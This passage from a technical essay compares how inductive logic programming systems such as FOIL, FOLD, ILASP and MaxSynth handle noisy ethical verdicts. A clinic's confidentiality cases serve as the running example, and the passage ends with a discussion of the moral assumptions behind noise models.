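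The 85% figure might suggest that FOIL would accept the bare rule about disclosures, which is 95% accurate. It would not, because the length limit never stops it. With four features and one variable, a condition costs 3 bits, so three conditions cost 9 − log₂6, or about 6.4 bits. Even a rule that covers a single case out of 200 is allowed 7.6 bits. FOIL can therefore keep adding conditions until it has excluded all five deviant verdicts:

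```
wrong(X) :- not consent(X), not threat(X), not abroad(X).
wrong(X) :- not consent(X), not victim(X), not abroad(X).
```

These rules contain both the genuine exception and the false one for patients abroad. On this case base, a noise-tolerant learner reaches the same perfect fit as a strict one.

Quinlan and Cameron-Jones concede that the length limit does not adequately prevent overfitting. They report that two descendants of FOIL, mFOIL and FOSSIL, did much better on a chess task with moderate noise. mFOIL replaces the limit with a test of statistical significance, and FOSSIL uses a measure of correlation to decide when to stop.

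### Learning exceptions from the leftovers

FOLD looks for a pattern in the negative examples that an inexact rule still covers. Khan and Belle trace this idea to 1995 work by Dimopoulos and Kakas, which used such patterns to learn a hierarchy of rules. In a typical hierarchy, birds fly, penguins are an exception, and superpenguins, an imaginary kind that can fly, are an exception to that exception.

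Shakerin and colleagues gave FOLD a version of this problem in their example with damaged planes, which has eleven things: two ordinary birds, two penguins, two superpenguins, a cat and four planes, two of them damaged. In the background knowledge, superpenguins are penguins and penguins are birds. The ordinary birds, the superpenguins and the undamaged planes fly, six things in all.

FOLD chooses each condition by its information gain, a measure it takes from FOIL:

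gain = t × (log₂ [p₁/(p₁ + n₁)] − log₂ [p₀/(p₀ + n₀)])

The rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before FOLD adds the condition, and p₁ and n₁ afterwards. The factor t is the number of positive examples that the rule still covers. Applied to the eleven things, the formula gives these steps:

1. The starting rule, "everything flies", is right about six of the eleven. Adding "superpenguin" gains 1.75 bits, "bird" gains 1.16 and "plane" loses 0.25. FOLD therefore learns first that superpenguins fly, and sets them aside.
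2. "Bird" and "plane" now tie. If FOLD takes "plane", two planes fly, two do not, and no further condition helps. FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples, finds that "damaged" picks out both planes that don't fly, and makes damaged planes an exception.
3. The same procedure with "bird" leaves the two ordinary penguins over. FOLD makes penguins an exception.

Superpenguins count as abnormal birds under the last rule, but they fly because a separate rule covers them. FOLD reaches the right answers without nesting one exception inside another.

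The procedure works only if the file records something that the leftovers have in common. If the file described the two ordinary penguins only as birds, the swapped search would find nothing to separate them from the birds that fly. FOLD could not then fall back on the inexact rule, because its hypotheses never cover a negative example, as Shakerin and colleagues prove. Instead, it lists the positive examples by name, so the result would name the two ordinary birds and lose the general rule that birds fly.

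If some leftovers share a pattern and others do not, FOLD writes a rule for the first group and lists the rest by name as exceptions. What becomes of the five deviant verdicts in the running example therefore depends on what the clinic's forms record. (FOLD's defaults contain no "not" apart from the one that introduces exceptions, so this assumes that the file treats missing consent as a feature.)

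| Features on the form besides consent | Three genuine exceptions | Two mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| threat, victim and location | general rule | general rule |
| threat and victim | general rule | listed by name |
| location | listed by name | general rule |
| none | no exception; FOLD lists the 95 wrongful disclosures | no exception; FOLD lists the 95 wrongful disclosures |

The second row shows the result one would want, where FOLD learns the principle as a rule and lists two verdicts for somebody to check. In the third row, it learns the mistake as a rule and lists the genuine exceptions as if they were noise. Shakerin and colleagues present these lists as a way to help detect noisy data, but as with the jet, a name may be listed only because the file lacks a feature.

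### When FOLD-R++ starts looking for exceptions

*FOLD-R++* (2021) introduced a parameter called *ratio*. The learner stops adding conditions to the default when further conditions add no information or when the share of negative examples falls below the ratio. It then looks for exceptions in the same way as FOLD. FOLD-R++ also allows "not" in the default itself, so it can often exclude the same cases with either an extra condition or an exception.

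The ratio can greatly affect the size of the hypothesis. On census data about adults' incomes, raising the ratio from 0 to 0.5 reduced the output from hundreds of rules to 13, and the running time from about ten minutes to about ten seconds. Having fewer rules is a considerable advantage when people have to read and check ethical rules.

But the ratio does not separate exceptions from errors. After FOLD-R++ adds the condition "no consent" in the running example, 95 positive and 5 negative examples remain. At a ratio of 0.5, it would stop adding conditions and learn two exceptions, one for a threat to an identifiable victim and one for patients abroad. At 0, it would keep adding conditions to the default, such as "not abroad", until no negative examples remained. Before any pruning, both settings make all five disclosures permissible. They differ only in whether the false exception appears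 under `ab` or among the conditions of the main rule.

Later FOLD algorithms keep the same design. *FOLD-TR* (2022) adapts FOLD-R++ to ranking and describes the ratio as a way for users to control how deeply exceptions are nested. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* mentions that FOLD-SE and FOLD-RM are newer and have more advanced features, but uses FOLD-R++, partly because the other two were harder to obtain.

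### One predicate for every exception

Khan and Belle use a different method to learn similar rules. They first use ProbFOIL, a relative of FOIL that can handle probabilities, to learn a rule that names every exception, such as "birds fly if they are not penguins, ostriches or dodos". Their program then groups the excluded categories under a new predicate, `ab_bird`, marks each penguin, ostrich and dodo in the data as an abnormal bird, and runs ProbFOIL again. The second run returns a shorter rule, "birds fly unless they are abnormal".

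ProbFOIL normally guards against needless conditions with a significance test that penalises long rules. Khan and Belle set the test's threshold to zero because their method needs the long rule as input. Without the test, a condition based on one or two cases is much more likely to remain in the rule.

The second run also makes the rule appear more certain. In Khan and Belle's example, the rule that birds fly has probability 0.96, which rises to 1 once abnormal birds are excluded. In the running example, the probability of "disclosure without consent is wrong" would likewise rise from 0.95 to 1. But if two of the excluded verdicts are mistakes, the program reaches that certainty by treating those mistakes as exceptions.

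The method may even handle the false exception more easily than the genuine one, because it collects single categories that the rule excludes. "Abroad" is a single category, but a threat to an identifiable victim combines two. If the program listed "threat" as an abnormal category, it would excuse the ten disclosures that involved a threat but no victim, all of which were wrong. Somebody would have to define the combination as its own category before the method could use it.

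ProbFOIL would probably handle an isolated mistake differently. If one robin among many were labelled "does not fly", excluding all robins would lose far more correct answers than it gained. ProbFOIL would presumably leave that robin uncovered, and the rule could not reach probability 1. The method is therefore most vulnerable to mistakes that share a category, as the two patients abroad do.

Khan and Belle didn't test any of this. They generated their bird data, and they list the assumption of complete and correct data among their method's limitations. They do discuss a related ambiguity. If every bird in the data is alive, the data cannot show whether penguins are exceptions among birds or among living things, and Khan and Belle see no way to settle this except to include at least one dead bird. For the disclosures, the equivalent of the dead bird would be a patient abroad whose verdict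 did not come from the faulty form.

### Four thresholds, four sets of rules

The effect of an accuracy threshold is easiest to see with a simple learner. It begins with the bare rule about disclosure without consent and adds conditions only until a rule reaches the threshold. If several rules pass, it takes the one that covers the most cases. It measures accuracy on the whole case base, and it adds further rules if some wrongful disclosures remain uncovered. These are the rules that matter:

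| Conditions added to "no consent" | Cases covered | Recorded as wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 95 | 0.950 |
| not abroad | 98 | 95 | 0.969 |
| no threat | 87 | 85 | 0.977 |
| no victim | 87 | 85 | 0.977 |
| not abroad, no threat | 85 | 85 | 1.000 |
| not abroad, no victim | 85 | 85 | 1.000 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the bare rule passes and the learner ignores all five deviant verdicts. At 0.96, the bare rule fails, and the widest rule that passes is the one with "not abroad". That rule includes an exception for the faulty form but leaves out the genuine exception.

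At a threshold of 0.97, that rule fails too. The learner accepts "no threat", which leaves uncovered the ten disclosures with a threat but no victim, so it then accepts "no victim" to cover them. Together, these rules correctly make disclosure without consent wrong unless there is both a threat and a victim. At 0.98, neither rule passes unless "not abroad" is added, so the learner writes both exceptions.

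| Threshold | Exceptions in the learned rules | Recorded verdicts covered | Correct verdicts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 195 | 197 |
| 0.96 | patient abroad | 197 | 195 |
| 0.97 | threat and victim | 198 | 200 |
| 0.98 | both | 200 | 198 |

If a user raised the threshold step by step, they would see the rules fit the recorded verdicts better each time, but the rules themselves would get worse, then better, then worse again. The correct rules appear only when the threshold is between about 0.969 and 0.977, and nothing the user can see identifies that range.

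Knowing the error rate would not help either. A user who knew that exactly two of the 100 verdicts on disclosures without consent were mistaken would naturally require 98% accuracy, but the learner still keeps the mistake at that threshold.

The range also changes when the case base does. If the clinic added 100 ordinary disclosures without consent, all correctly recorded as wrong, the bare rule would be right about 195 of 200 cases, or 97.5%. It would then pass at 0.97, the setting that had produced the correct rules, and the exception for threats would be lost even though nobody had questioned it or supplied evidence against it.

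If the case base had two genuine exceptions and three mistaken verdicts about patients abroad, with everything else the same, no threshold would work. The rule with "not abroad" would be right in 95 of 97 cases (0.979) and the rule with "no threat" in 85 of 88 (0.966). Since the first rule is both wider and more accurate, the learner would never choose the second. As the threshold changed, the learner would go from accepting no exceptions to accepting only the false one, then both. A user would have to know which deviant verdicts were mistaken to choose the right threshold in advance, and a user who knew that could simply correct them.

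Aleph's default rule selection does no better on the original 200 cases. It selects the acceptable rule with the highest score p − n. The bare rule scores 95 − 5 = 90, the rule with "not abroad" scores 95 − 3 = 92, and the rule with "no threat" scores 85 − 2 = 83. If the settings allow three negative examples, Aleph selects "not abroad" and learns only the false exception. Under tighter settings, it selects a rule that covers no negative examples, which scores 85, and learns both exceptions. No value of `noise` or `minacc` makes it select the correct rules. Subtracting the length of a rule from its score, as Aleph's compression score does, still leaves "not abroad" one point ahead of the bare rule.

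### Requiring a minimum number of cases

A user could instead require every exception to cover a minimum number of cases. This suits learners that write exceptions as separate rules, as FOLD does. In the running example, a minimum of two would keep both exceptions, three would keep only the genuine one, and four would discard both. Three works only because the genuine exception happens to have one more case than the mistake. If the genuine exception had two cases and the mistake had three, the same minimum would keep only the mistake.

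A coverage threshold is most likely to reject rare exceptions, and in ethics an exception may be rare simply because the situation is rare. For example, few patients threaten to kill someone their doctor can identify. A clinic might not see a fourth such case for years, while a faulty form could produce four mistaken verdicts in a week.

In Aleph, the effect of a minimum also depends on which verdict the user treats as positive. If Aleph has to define *wrong*, the exceptions are conditions inside rules that cover 85 cases or more, so a `minpos` of 4 does not touch them. If it has to define *permissible*, each exception needs a rule of its own:

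```
permissible(X) :- threat(X), victim(X).
permissible(X) :- abroad(X).
```

Both rules agree with every recorded verdict they apply to, so no accuracy threshold can exclude either of them. Once Aleph has learned that disclosure with consent is permissible and removed those 100 cases, the first rule has three cases left to cover and the second has two. A `minpos` of 4 now discards both, although the user has changed only which of two opposite words the program has to define.

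A high minimum can also make an exception broader. When Aleph defines *wrong* and its rules may not cover any negative examples, its first rule may cover the 85 wrongful disclosures that involved no threat. The remaining ten, which involved a threat but no identifiable victim, need a second rule. With `minpos` at 11, Aleph rejects that rule, and the ten disclosures count as permissible because no rule classifies them as wrong. Under the resulting rules, a doctor could disclose a patient's confidences after any serious threat, even if nobody could tell whom the patient meant to harm.

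## Giving each verdict a penalty

A coverage threshold applies to each rule separately, regardless of how complicated the whole set of rules becomes. Some learners instead give every verdict a *penalty* and look for the hypothesis with the lowest total of rule length plus penalties for the verdicts it does not cover. They therefore write an exception only when the length it adds is less than the penalties for leaving the deviant verdicts uncovered.

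McCreath and Sharma thought that building hypotheses one rule at a time limited how well ILP systems could handle noise, so their system, Lime, evaluated whole hypotheses and searched for the most probable one (*ILP with Noise and Fixed Example Size*, 1997). ILASP, the learner from the coin example, uses penalties, as do FastLAS, a faster related system, and a version of Popper, another ILP system.

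### Length plus penalties

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, define the score of a hypothesis H as

score(H) = |H| + the sum of the penalties of all verdicts that H does not cover

where |H| is the length of the hypothesis. ILASP always finds a hypothesis with the lowest score in its hypothesis space. If it returns bad rules, the fault therefore lies in the score, the hypothesis space or the verdicts, and a longer search would not help.

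A penalty is either a positive whole number or infinite. Any hypothesis that leaves a verdict with an infinite penalty uncovered has an infinite score, so ILASP rejects it. According to the *Noisy Examples* page of the ILASP manual, an example with no stated penalty has an infinite one. If a user forgets to enter penalties, ILASP therefore accepts only hypotheses that cover every verdict.

Two of the clinic's cases might look like this in an ILASP file:

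```
#pos(d1@2, {}, {wrong}, {threat. victim.}).
#pos(d9@2, {wrong}, {}, {}).
```

The number after `@` is the penalty. The three pairs of braces contain, in order, what the rules must conclude, what they must not conclude, and the facts of the case. In d1, the patient had threatened an identifiable victim and the verdict was "permissible", so the rules must not conclude `wrong`. Case d9 is an ordinary disclosure without consent. Its last braces are empty because negation as failure treats consent as absent unless the facts include it.

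Law, Russo and Broda (2017), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, an earlier manual, count each condition and conclusion as 1, so the bare rule about disclosures, `wrong :- not consent.`, has length 2. (It needs no variable and no condition `disclosure`, since each case has its own set of facts and all 200 are disclosures.)

### When an exception pays for itself

Suppose an exception would add ℓ conditions and conclusions to a hypothesis. It would cover k verdicts that the hypothesis had left uncovered, but lose m verdicts that it used to cover. If every verdict has the same penalty p, the score changes by ℓ − p(k − m), so the exception lowers the score when

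p(k − m) > ℓ

The learner adds an exception when this reduces the total penalty by more than it lengthens the hypothesis. If the two amounts are equal, the learner may return the hypothesis with or without the exception.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cases and a rule of length 2 that covers both. If both penalties are infinite, ILASP must learn the rule. If both are 1, learning nothing leaves one case uncovered and scores 1, which beats the rule's score of 2.

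The break-even rule does not depend on how many verdicts the hypothesis already covers. With an accuracy threshold of 0.97, adding 100 ordinary disclosures to the clinic's file removed the exception for threats. Adding them would make no difference under the break-even rule, because the exception would still save the same penalties and add the same length. But adding another 200 cases in the original proportions would double the number of deviant verdicts of each kind, which has the same effect as doubling p.

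Law and colleagues discuss an older system that changed its rules only if the change covered more than one additional example. They point out that in a large data set, the same change can happen to cover two noisy examples. They see penalties as an improvement because a small share of the examples carries only a small penalty relative to the total. But the learner compares that penalty with the length of the exception. If two mistaken verdicts share a feature that a single condition can exclude, the exception avoids more in penalties than it adds in length, at any whole-number penalty and however large the case base.

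### The 200 disclosures at different penalties

The two mistaken verdicts about patients abroad share exactly such a feature. The shortest rules that fit the whole file are

```
wrong :- not consent, not abroad, not ab.
ab :- threat, victim.
```

with a length of 4 + 3 = 7. Without `not abroad`, they contain only the genuine exception and have length 6. Without `not ab` and the second rule, they contain only the false exception and have length 3. If all 200 verdicts have the same penalty p, the scores are as follows.

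| Exceptions in the rules | Length | Verdicts uncovered | Score | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 5 | 2 + 5p | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| patient abroad | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3p | **6** | 9 | 12 |
| threat and victim | 6 | 2 | 6 + 2p | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| both | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **7** | **7** |

At p = 1, ILASP keeps the mistake and discards the principle. At p = 2 or more, it learns both exceptions and so reproduces every recorded verdict, including the two false ones.

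No uniform penalty, even a fractional one, gives the correct rules. The correct rules have a lower total than the bare rule only if 6 + 2p < 2 + 5p, so p must be above 4/3. They have a lower total than the rules with both exceptions only if 6 + 2p < 7, so p must be below 1/2. The false exception adds less to the rules for each verdict it covers, since it needs one condition to cover two verdicts, while the genuine exception needs four conditions and conclusions to cover three.

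Protecting the genuine exceptions would not help. If an ethicist is certain about the three cases with a threat and a victim and gives them infinite penalties, ILASP must learn the principle. But it still adds `not abroad`, because that condition adds 1 to the total ILASP minimises and removes at least 2 from it.

The result also depends on which word the program has to define, as it did with Aleph's `minpos`. If ILASP defines *permissible*, each exception again needs its own rule. The genuine exception now adds 3 to the program's length and covers three verdicts, while the false one adds 2 and covers two. At p = 1, all four hypotheses score 7, so the correct one ties with the other three. At p = 2, ILASP again writes both exceptions.

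### Leaving the location off the form

If the clinic's forms did not record where the patient was, no rule could cover the two mistaken verdicts without losing the 75 ordinary wrongful disclosures. Only two of the four hypotheses remain:

| Exceptions in the rules | Score | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 + 5p | **7** | 12 |
| threat and victim | 6 + 2p | 8 | **10** |

Any finite penalty of 2 or more now gives the correct rules. This is an advantage over a strict learner, which would find no acceptable rules for this file. A learner that uses penalties leaves a mistaken verdict uncovered when no short exception would fit it, so it handles isolated mistakes well but does badly when mistakes follow a pattern in the recorded features.

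Leaving features out does not always help, because without the boxes for threats and victims the learner would not have learned the principle at any finite penalty.

The result also depends on the hypothesis space. If rules could mention case numbers, a rule excusing one numbered case would have length 2. At p = 3, ILASP would then learn the genuine exception and list the two mistaken verdicts by number, for a score of 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 instead of 12. Someone could use that list to find the faulty forms, as they could with the names that FOLD lists.

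### FastLAS and the price of a condition

ILASP writes out its whole hypothesis space before it starts to search, which limits how large the space can be. FastLAS uses the examples to build a smaller set of candidate rules that is still sufficient for an optimal solution. According to *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026), FastLAS can handle tens of thousands of examples, although it cannot learn some kinds of rule that ILASP can.

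FastLAS also lets the user decide what rules cost. Its score is

S(H) = the sum of the costs of all rules in H + the sum of the penalties of all uncovered examples

and the user defines the cost of a rule in a short program of its own. Charging 1 for each condition and conclusion reproduces ILASP's measure of length. If the user defines no costs, every rule is free. Exceptions then cost nothing, and the slightest penalty is enough to make the learner fit every verdict it can.

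In one of D'Asaro's examples, the penalties decide what FastLAS learns. Two cases have the same description but require opposite conclusions about p. When the case that requires p has a penalty of 3 and the other has a penalty of 1, FastLAS learns that p is always true. When D'Asaro swaps the penalties, FastLAS learns nothing, so p is always false. In another example, an access log fits two equally short policies, one based on a person's role and one on their security clearance. Adding a penalty of 1 for any condition about roles makes FastLAS choose the policy based on clearance.

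The clinic could use such charges against the false exception. A user who believes that a patient's location seldom matters morally might charge 5 for any condition about location and 1 for everything else. At p = 2, the four hypotheses in the first table would then score 12, 13, 10 and 11, and the correct rules would win. The false exception would still win again if the penalty were high enough.

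This solution requires somebody to suspect the feature in advance, but they don't need to know which verdicts are mistaken. It also makes it harder to learn a genuine exception that depends on location, such as one for patients in a country whose law requires disclosure. But the moral assumption appears in the scoring program, where other people can read and object to it.

Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026) used this feature of FastLAS in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, where they applied a later version, FastLAS2, to forecasts for a region of Italy. They also considered FOLD-RM, a relative of FOLD-R++, but it lacked user-defined costs and could not use rules as background knowledge.

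### Popper's fixed exchange rate

Popper originally accepted only hypotheses that fit every example. *Noisy Popper*, from *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2021), relaxed this requirement, but it could learn only small programs. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, then introduced MaxSynth, which scores a hypothesis by

size + false negatives + false positives

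Size is the same measure as ILASP's length. If the program defines *wrong*, a false negative is an act that is recorded as wrong but that the rules permit, and a false positive is an act that is recorded as permissible but that the rules classify as wrong. MDL, or *minimum description length*, is the principle that the best hypothesis gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the rules and their exceptions.

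MaxSynth finds small sets of rules that each cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover negative ones. It passes these to a solver that picks the combination with the lowest score. The method has no noise setting, which Hocquette and colleagues present as an advantage over a system that needs to know the noise level. But each error counts as much as one condition, so the method in effect applies a fixed penalty of 1 per error.

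On the clinic's file, MaxSynth would therefore keep only the false exception, which gives the lowest score. The bare rule would score 7, the rule with only the false exception 6, the rule with only the genuine exception 8, and the rule with both 8. MaxSynth's rules cannot contain "not", so the file would need features such as "no consent" and "in the country".

The formula also implies a minimum number of cases for each rule. A rule that is longer than the number of positive examples it covers can never be part of the best hypothesis, because dropping it would lower the score. If the program had to define *permissible*, the rule about a threat and a victim would have length 3 and cover exactly three cases, so the score would be the same with or without it. With only two such cases, MaxSynth would discard the rule.

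In *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, Hocquette and Cropper (2026) tested whether a different formula would do better. They extended Popper to support seven cost functions and compared the results on more than 1,000 tasks. Since Popper finds the best hypothesis under each function, differences in the results come from the functions and not from shortcuts in the search. No function was best in every domain, but minimising errors alone and minimising description length did best overall. Minimising description length performed poorly when there were few positive examples. Preferring shorter hypotheses sometimes improved accuracy on new cases and sometimes reduced it.

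None of the seven would give the correct rules for the clinic. Six minimise errors before size, or ignore size altogether. Since a perfect fit exists, all six would select one and reproduce the two mistaken verdicts. The seventh, MaxSynth's formula, keeps only the false exception.

### What a penalty implies about error rates

Law and colleagues likewise argue that ILASP, unlike systems with a threshold, does not require the user to specify the level of noise in advance. The user doesn't enter a noise level, but setting a penalty amounts to making an assumption about it.

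Suppose each verdict has the same probability e of being mistaken, independently of the others. If a hypothesis is true and leaves u of N verdicts uncovered, the probability of the recorded verdicts is

(1 − e)ᴺ⁻ᵘ × eᵘ

Suppose also that longer hypotheses are less probable to begin with, and that each condition or conclusion costs c bits. A hypothesis of length L then has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−cL). Multiplying the two probabilities and taking the negative logarithm gives, apart from terms that are the same for every hypothesis,

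cL + u × log₂((1 − e)/e)

The most probable hypothesis is the one with the lowest value. Dividing by c turns this into L + pu, which is ILASP's score with a uniform penalty of

p = log₂((1 − e)/e) / c

Solving for e gives the error rate that matches a given penalty:

e = 1/(1 + 2^(cp))

With four features and one variable, a condition takes 3 bits to encode under FOIL's scheme. If c = 3, a penalty of 1 corresponds to an error rate of 1/9, or about 11%, a penalty of 2 to 1/65, or about 1.5%, and a penalty of 3 to about 0.2%. Small changes in the penalty therefore make a large difference to the error rate the learner assumes for the verdicts.

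The error rate that a given penalty matches also depends on how many features the forms record. With 16 features instead of four, a condition would take 5 bits, and a penalty of 1 would match an error rate of about 3%.

For the clinic's file, the formula gives these ranges:

| Assumed error rate (c = 3) | Penalty | Exceptions learned |
|---|---|---|
| about 26% to 49% | below 1/2 | none |
| about 6% to 26% | 1/2 to 4/3 | patient abroad |
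| below about 6% | above 4/3 | both |

The true rate is 2 in 200, or 1%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 2.2. A user who knew the rate and set the penalty accordingly would get both exceptions. The formula fails here because it assumes that mistakes are independent, whereas one faulty form caused both of these. If 1% of verdicts were mistaken at random, the chance that the only two patients abroad both had mistaken verdicts would be 1 in 10,000, so a real exception would be a much better explanation.

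*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that measures everything in bits and lets the user state in advance how reliable the rules should be. In the paper's worked example, the learner has to define a property of whole numbers that 2 and 5 have and 3 does not. The candidate rule is that all primes have it. The method estimates that this rule is right with probability 0.88 where it applies, so each correct label takes about 0.2 bits and the incorrect one about 3.1. The full message, including the rule itself, takes 17.5 bits.

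Sharma and colleagues compared this measure with MaxSynth's formula. The measure did better at all eight training sizes they tried, from one example to 500, and in 11 of 12 comparisons that varied the mix of positive and negative examples. It did no better on noisy data. They gave random labels to between 10% and 50% of the examples, but their prior for noisy tasks implied an error rate of only about 1 in 5,000, which they suspect was too optimistic. An explicit error rate lets users see what they are assuming, but they still have to choose an accurate one.

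The method might not help with the clinic's mistake either. It penalises a condition less the more facts there are about its feature. Like MaxSynth, it would have to express the false exception as a condition that the patient is in the country. That is true of 198 cases, so the method would penalise the condition especially lightly.

### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Law and colleagues (2018) tested ILASP3, then the current version of the system, by deliberately mislabelling examples. In one experiment, it had to learn whether a graph is Hamiltonian, meaning that some route visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The training sets contained 20 to 200 small graphs, half of them Hamiltonian, with 5, 10 or 20% labelled wrongly. They repeated each test 50 times and checked the learned rules on 1,000 new graphs. Average accuracy reached well over 90% even with 20% of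 the labels wrong, although noisier data required more examples. With few examples, ILASP3 was more likely to learn rules that fit wrong labels or contradicted correct ones.

In the other experiment, it had to learn a traveller's preferences, such as a wish to avoid walking through high-crime areas, from pairs of journeys. Each pair had a penalty of 1. With up to 20% of the pairs mislabelled, average accuracy was again over 90%. Law and colleagues worried that accuracy might stay high at any level of noise because the hypothesis space contained no bad hypotheses. They raised the noise to 40%, and accuracy fell to just under 80%.

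These results show that learning with penalties can work despite many wrong labels, but Law and colleagues chose the mislabelled examples at random. Random errors rarely share a feature that a short exception could pick out, so they resemble the errors in the clinic's file without the location. Neither experiment tested errors with a common cause, like those from the reversed boxes.

In a further comparison, up to 90% of the labels were wrong. On a task where ILASP3 had to learn "less than", it learned "greater than or equal to" once most of the labels were wrong. Law and colleagues consider this the right response, since the opposite rule then fits the data better. Likewise, a learner that gives every ethical verdict the same penalty will adopt the judges' errors if most verdicts of a given kind are mistaken.

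### One number for reliability, rarity and moral cost

The penalties in those experiments did not always reflect how reliable the labels were. Law and colleagues also tested ILASP3 on CAVIAR, a set of video data in which people had marked when two individuals were meeting. ILASP3 had to learn when meetings begin and end from 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments. The group of people meeting changed in only 22 of these pairs, and Law and colleagues gave each one a penalty of 100. They expected that with a penalty of 1 for every pair, ILASP3 would treat the changes as noise and learn no rules.

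With the higher penalty, ILASP3 outperformed OLED, a system designed for this kind of task. ILASP3 was correct on 83% of the events it predicted, compared with 68% for OLED, but it found 85% of the real events while OLED found 95%. ILASP3 scored 0.842 on F₁, which combines the two figures, and OLED scored 0.792.

The penalty of 100 was meant to stop the learner from ignoring a rare kind of event. Nobody had claimed that the 22 labels were especially reliable, but the penalty has the same effect as extreme confidence in them. If c were 3, it would match an error rate of less than 1 in 10⁹⁰, which no human annotator could achieve. So if one of the 22 labels had been wrong, the learner would still have strongly favoured rules that fit it.

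Some methods automatically adjust penalties for rarity. For several tasks, Law and colleagues multiplied 100 by the share of examples with the opposite label, so the rarer label got the higher penalty. This doesn't help with rare exceptions, because an exception can be rare even when its label is common. The clinic's file has 95 verdicts of "wrong" and 105 of "permissible", so the formula would give them penalties of 52.5 and 47.5 respectively. All five deviant verdicts would have the same penalty as the 100 ordinary disclosures with consent, and ILASP would learn both exceptions. To raise the penalty for the genuine exceptions alone, someone would first have to identify them.

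Parac and colleagues describe a system that learns the steps of a task from records made by unreliable sensors. It calculates each record's penalty by multiplying a weight for the rarity of the outcome by a count of how often the same record appears. They warn that infrequent records may receive low penalties because they look like noise, so the system may lose valid but rare behaviour. To reduce this risk, they generate additional records from the rules the system has already learned, and a setting controls how much these contribute to the count. This can preserve a rare pattern once the system has learned it, but it could also preserve a mistake.

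In ethics, a user may also want the penalty to reflect how bad an error would be. Suppose the clinic considers it ten times worse to permit a wrongful disclosure than to forbid a permissible one, so it gives "wrong" verdicts a penalty of 10 and "permissible" verdicts a penalty of 1. All five deviant verdicts are marked "permissible", and all four hypotheses cover every "wrong" verdict, so the scores are the same as at p = 1 and ILASP keeps only the false exception. The clinic wanted to be careful about confidentiality, but its rules now allow doctors to disclose the secrets of any patient abroad and forbid them to warn a potential victim. The clinic chose the low penalty to express a view about harm, but ILASP treats the "permissible" verdicts as unreliable, as if about one in nine were mistaken.

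Two of the cost functions in Hocquette and Cropper's study take moral cost to its limit by minimising one kind of error first, then the other, and using size to break ties. Without the location on the clinic's forms, a learner that first minimises false negatives must classify all 95 wrongful disclosures as wrong. It then minimises false positives and arrives at the correct rules. A learner that first minimises false positives must permit the two mislabelled disclosures, along with 75 ordinary wrongful disclosures that have the same description. Its rules make a disclosure without consent wrong if there was a threat or an identifiable victim but not both, and permissible if there was neither.

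## What each noise model assumes about moral truth

Setting a penalty means assuming something about how often verdicts are mistaken, and a verdict can be mistaken only if there is something it should match. For the two patients abroad, the verdicts should match the judges' own opinion, which the faulty form reversed. Someone who believes in no moral truths can still call the reversal an error and correct it.

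Other verdicts are mistaken because they don't match what the judge thinks on reflection. For example, a judge who overlooked a threat in the file may withdraw the verdict after a second reading. But if the judge stands by the verdict and everybody else rejects it, calling it a mistake requires a standard outside that judge, such as the agreement of competent people or a moral fact. No learner has a setting for choosing among these standards, but each way of handling deviant verdicts assumes something about how verdicts relate to the right answer. This assumption is part of its *noise model*.

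### No noise

A learner that must fit every verdict assumes that none of them is mistaken. The natural defence appeals to what philosophers call *supervenience*, the idea that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second act could be right if it matched this one in every other way, including the sum, the customers' trust, what he did with the money and all the consequences.

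Most philosophers accept some version of this, though they disagree about which other facts moral facts depend on. A few have doubts, including Alison Hills, who suggests that moral differences between otherwise identical cases may seem inconceivable only because we find it distasteful to imagine them.

If two cases with the same full description have opposite verdicts, supervenience implies that at least one verdict is mistaken, but it does not imply that verdicts are otherwise right. GenEth's search for contradictions relies on the same principle, but an ethicist who resolves a contradiction by adding a feature also assumes that both verdicts were correct.

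Supervenience also guarantees only that the verdict depends on the full description of a case, and a learner sees only a form. The clinic's form has four yes-or-no boxes, so it allows 16 descriptions. A strict learner needs the verdict to depend on those boxes alone, which supervenience does not guarantee. Even the false exception for patients abroad is consistent with supervenience, since being abroad is a descriptive difference.

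The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended a related principle, *universalizability*, under which anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of every relevantly similar act, whoever is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he separated two distinctions people often confuse. A principle is universal rather than singular if it refers to no individual. It is general rather than specific if it covers a wide class of acts, and generality is a matter of degree. For example, "Always give true evidence on oath" is universal but quite specific.

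FOLD's lists of named cases are singular, so by Hare's standard they are not moral principles. The exception for a threat to an identifiable victim is universal, but unfortunately the exception for patients abroad is too.

Hare's further test does separate them. In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he commits himself to a principle under which C should imprison B, which B is unlikely to want. Likewise, a judge who defended the exception for patients abroad would have to accept that doctors may disclose her own secrets whenever she travels. For the other exception, she would have to imagine being the threatened neighbour as well as the patient, because Hare's later theory gives equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected.

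This is a reason to reject one exception and keep the other, even though both fit the file. But a person has to apply the test, because the file doesn't record anyone's preferences. Hare also conceded at first that a "fanatic" could escape the test by putting an ideal above his own interests.

On one view, an act is wrong simply because the judge disapproves of it. A sincere verdict then cannot be mistaken, which makes the no-noise assumption true by definition, although the verdict can still be recorded wrongly. Anyone who rejects this view but uses a strict learner needs a different defence. The best is probably that a small, carefully reviewed set of verdicts may contain no errors, which depends on the quality of the review and requires no special view of morality.

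### One error rate for every verdict

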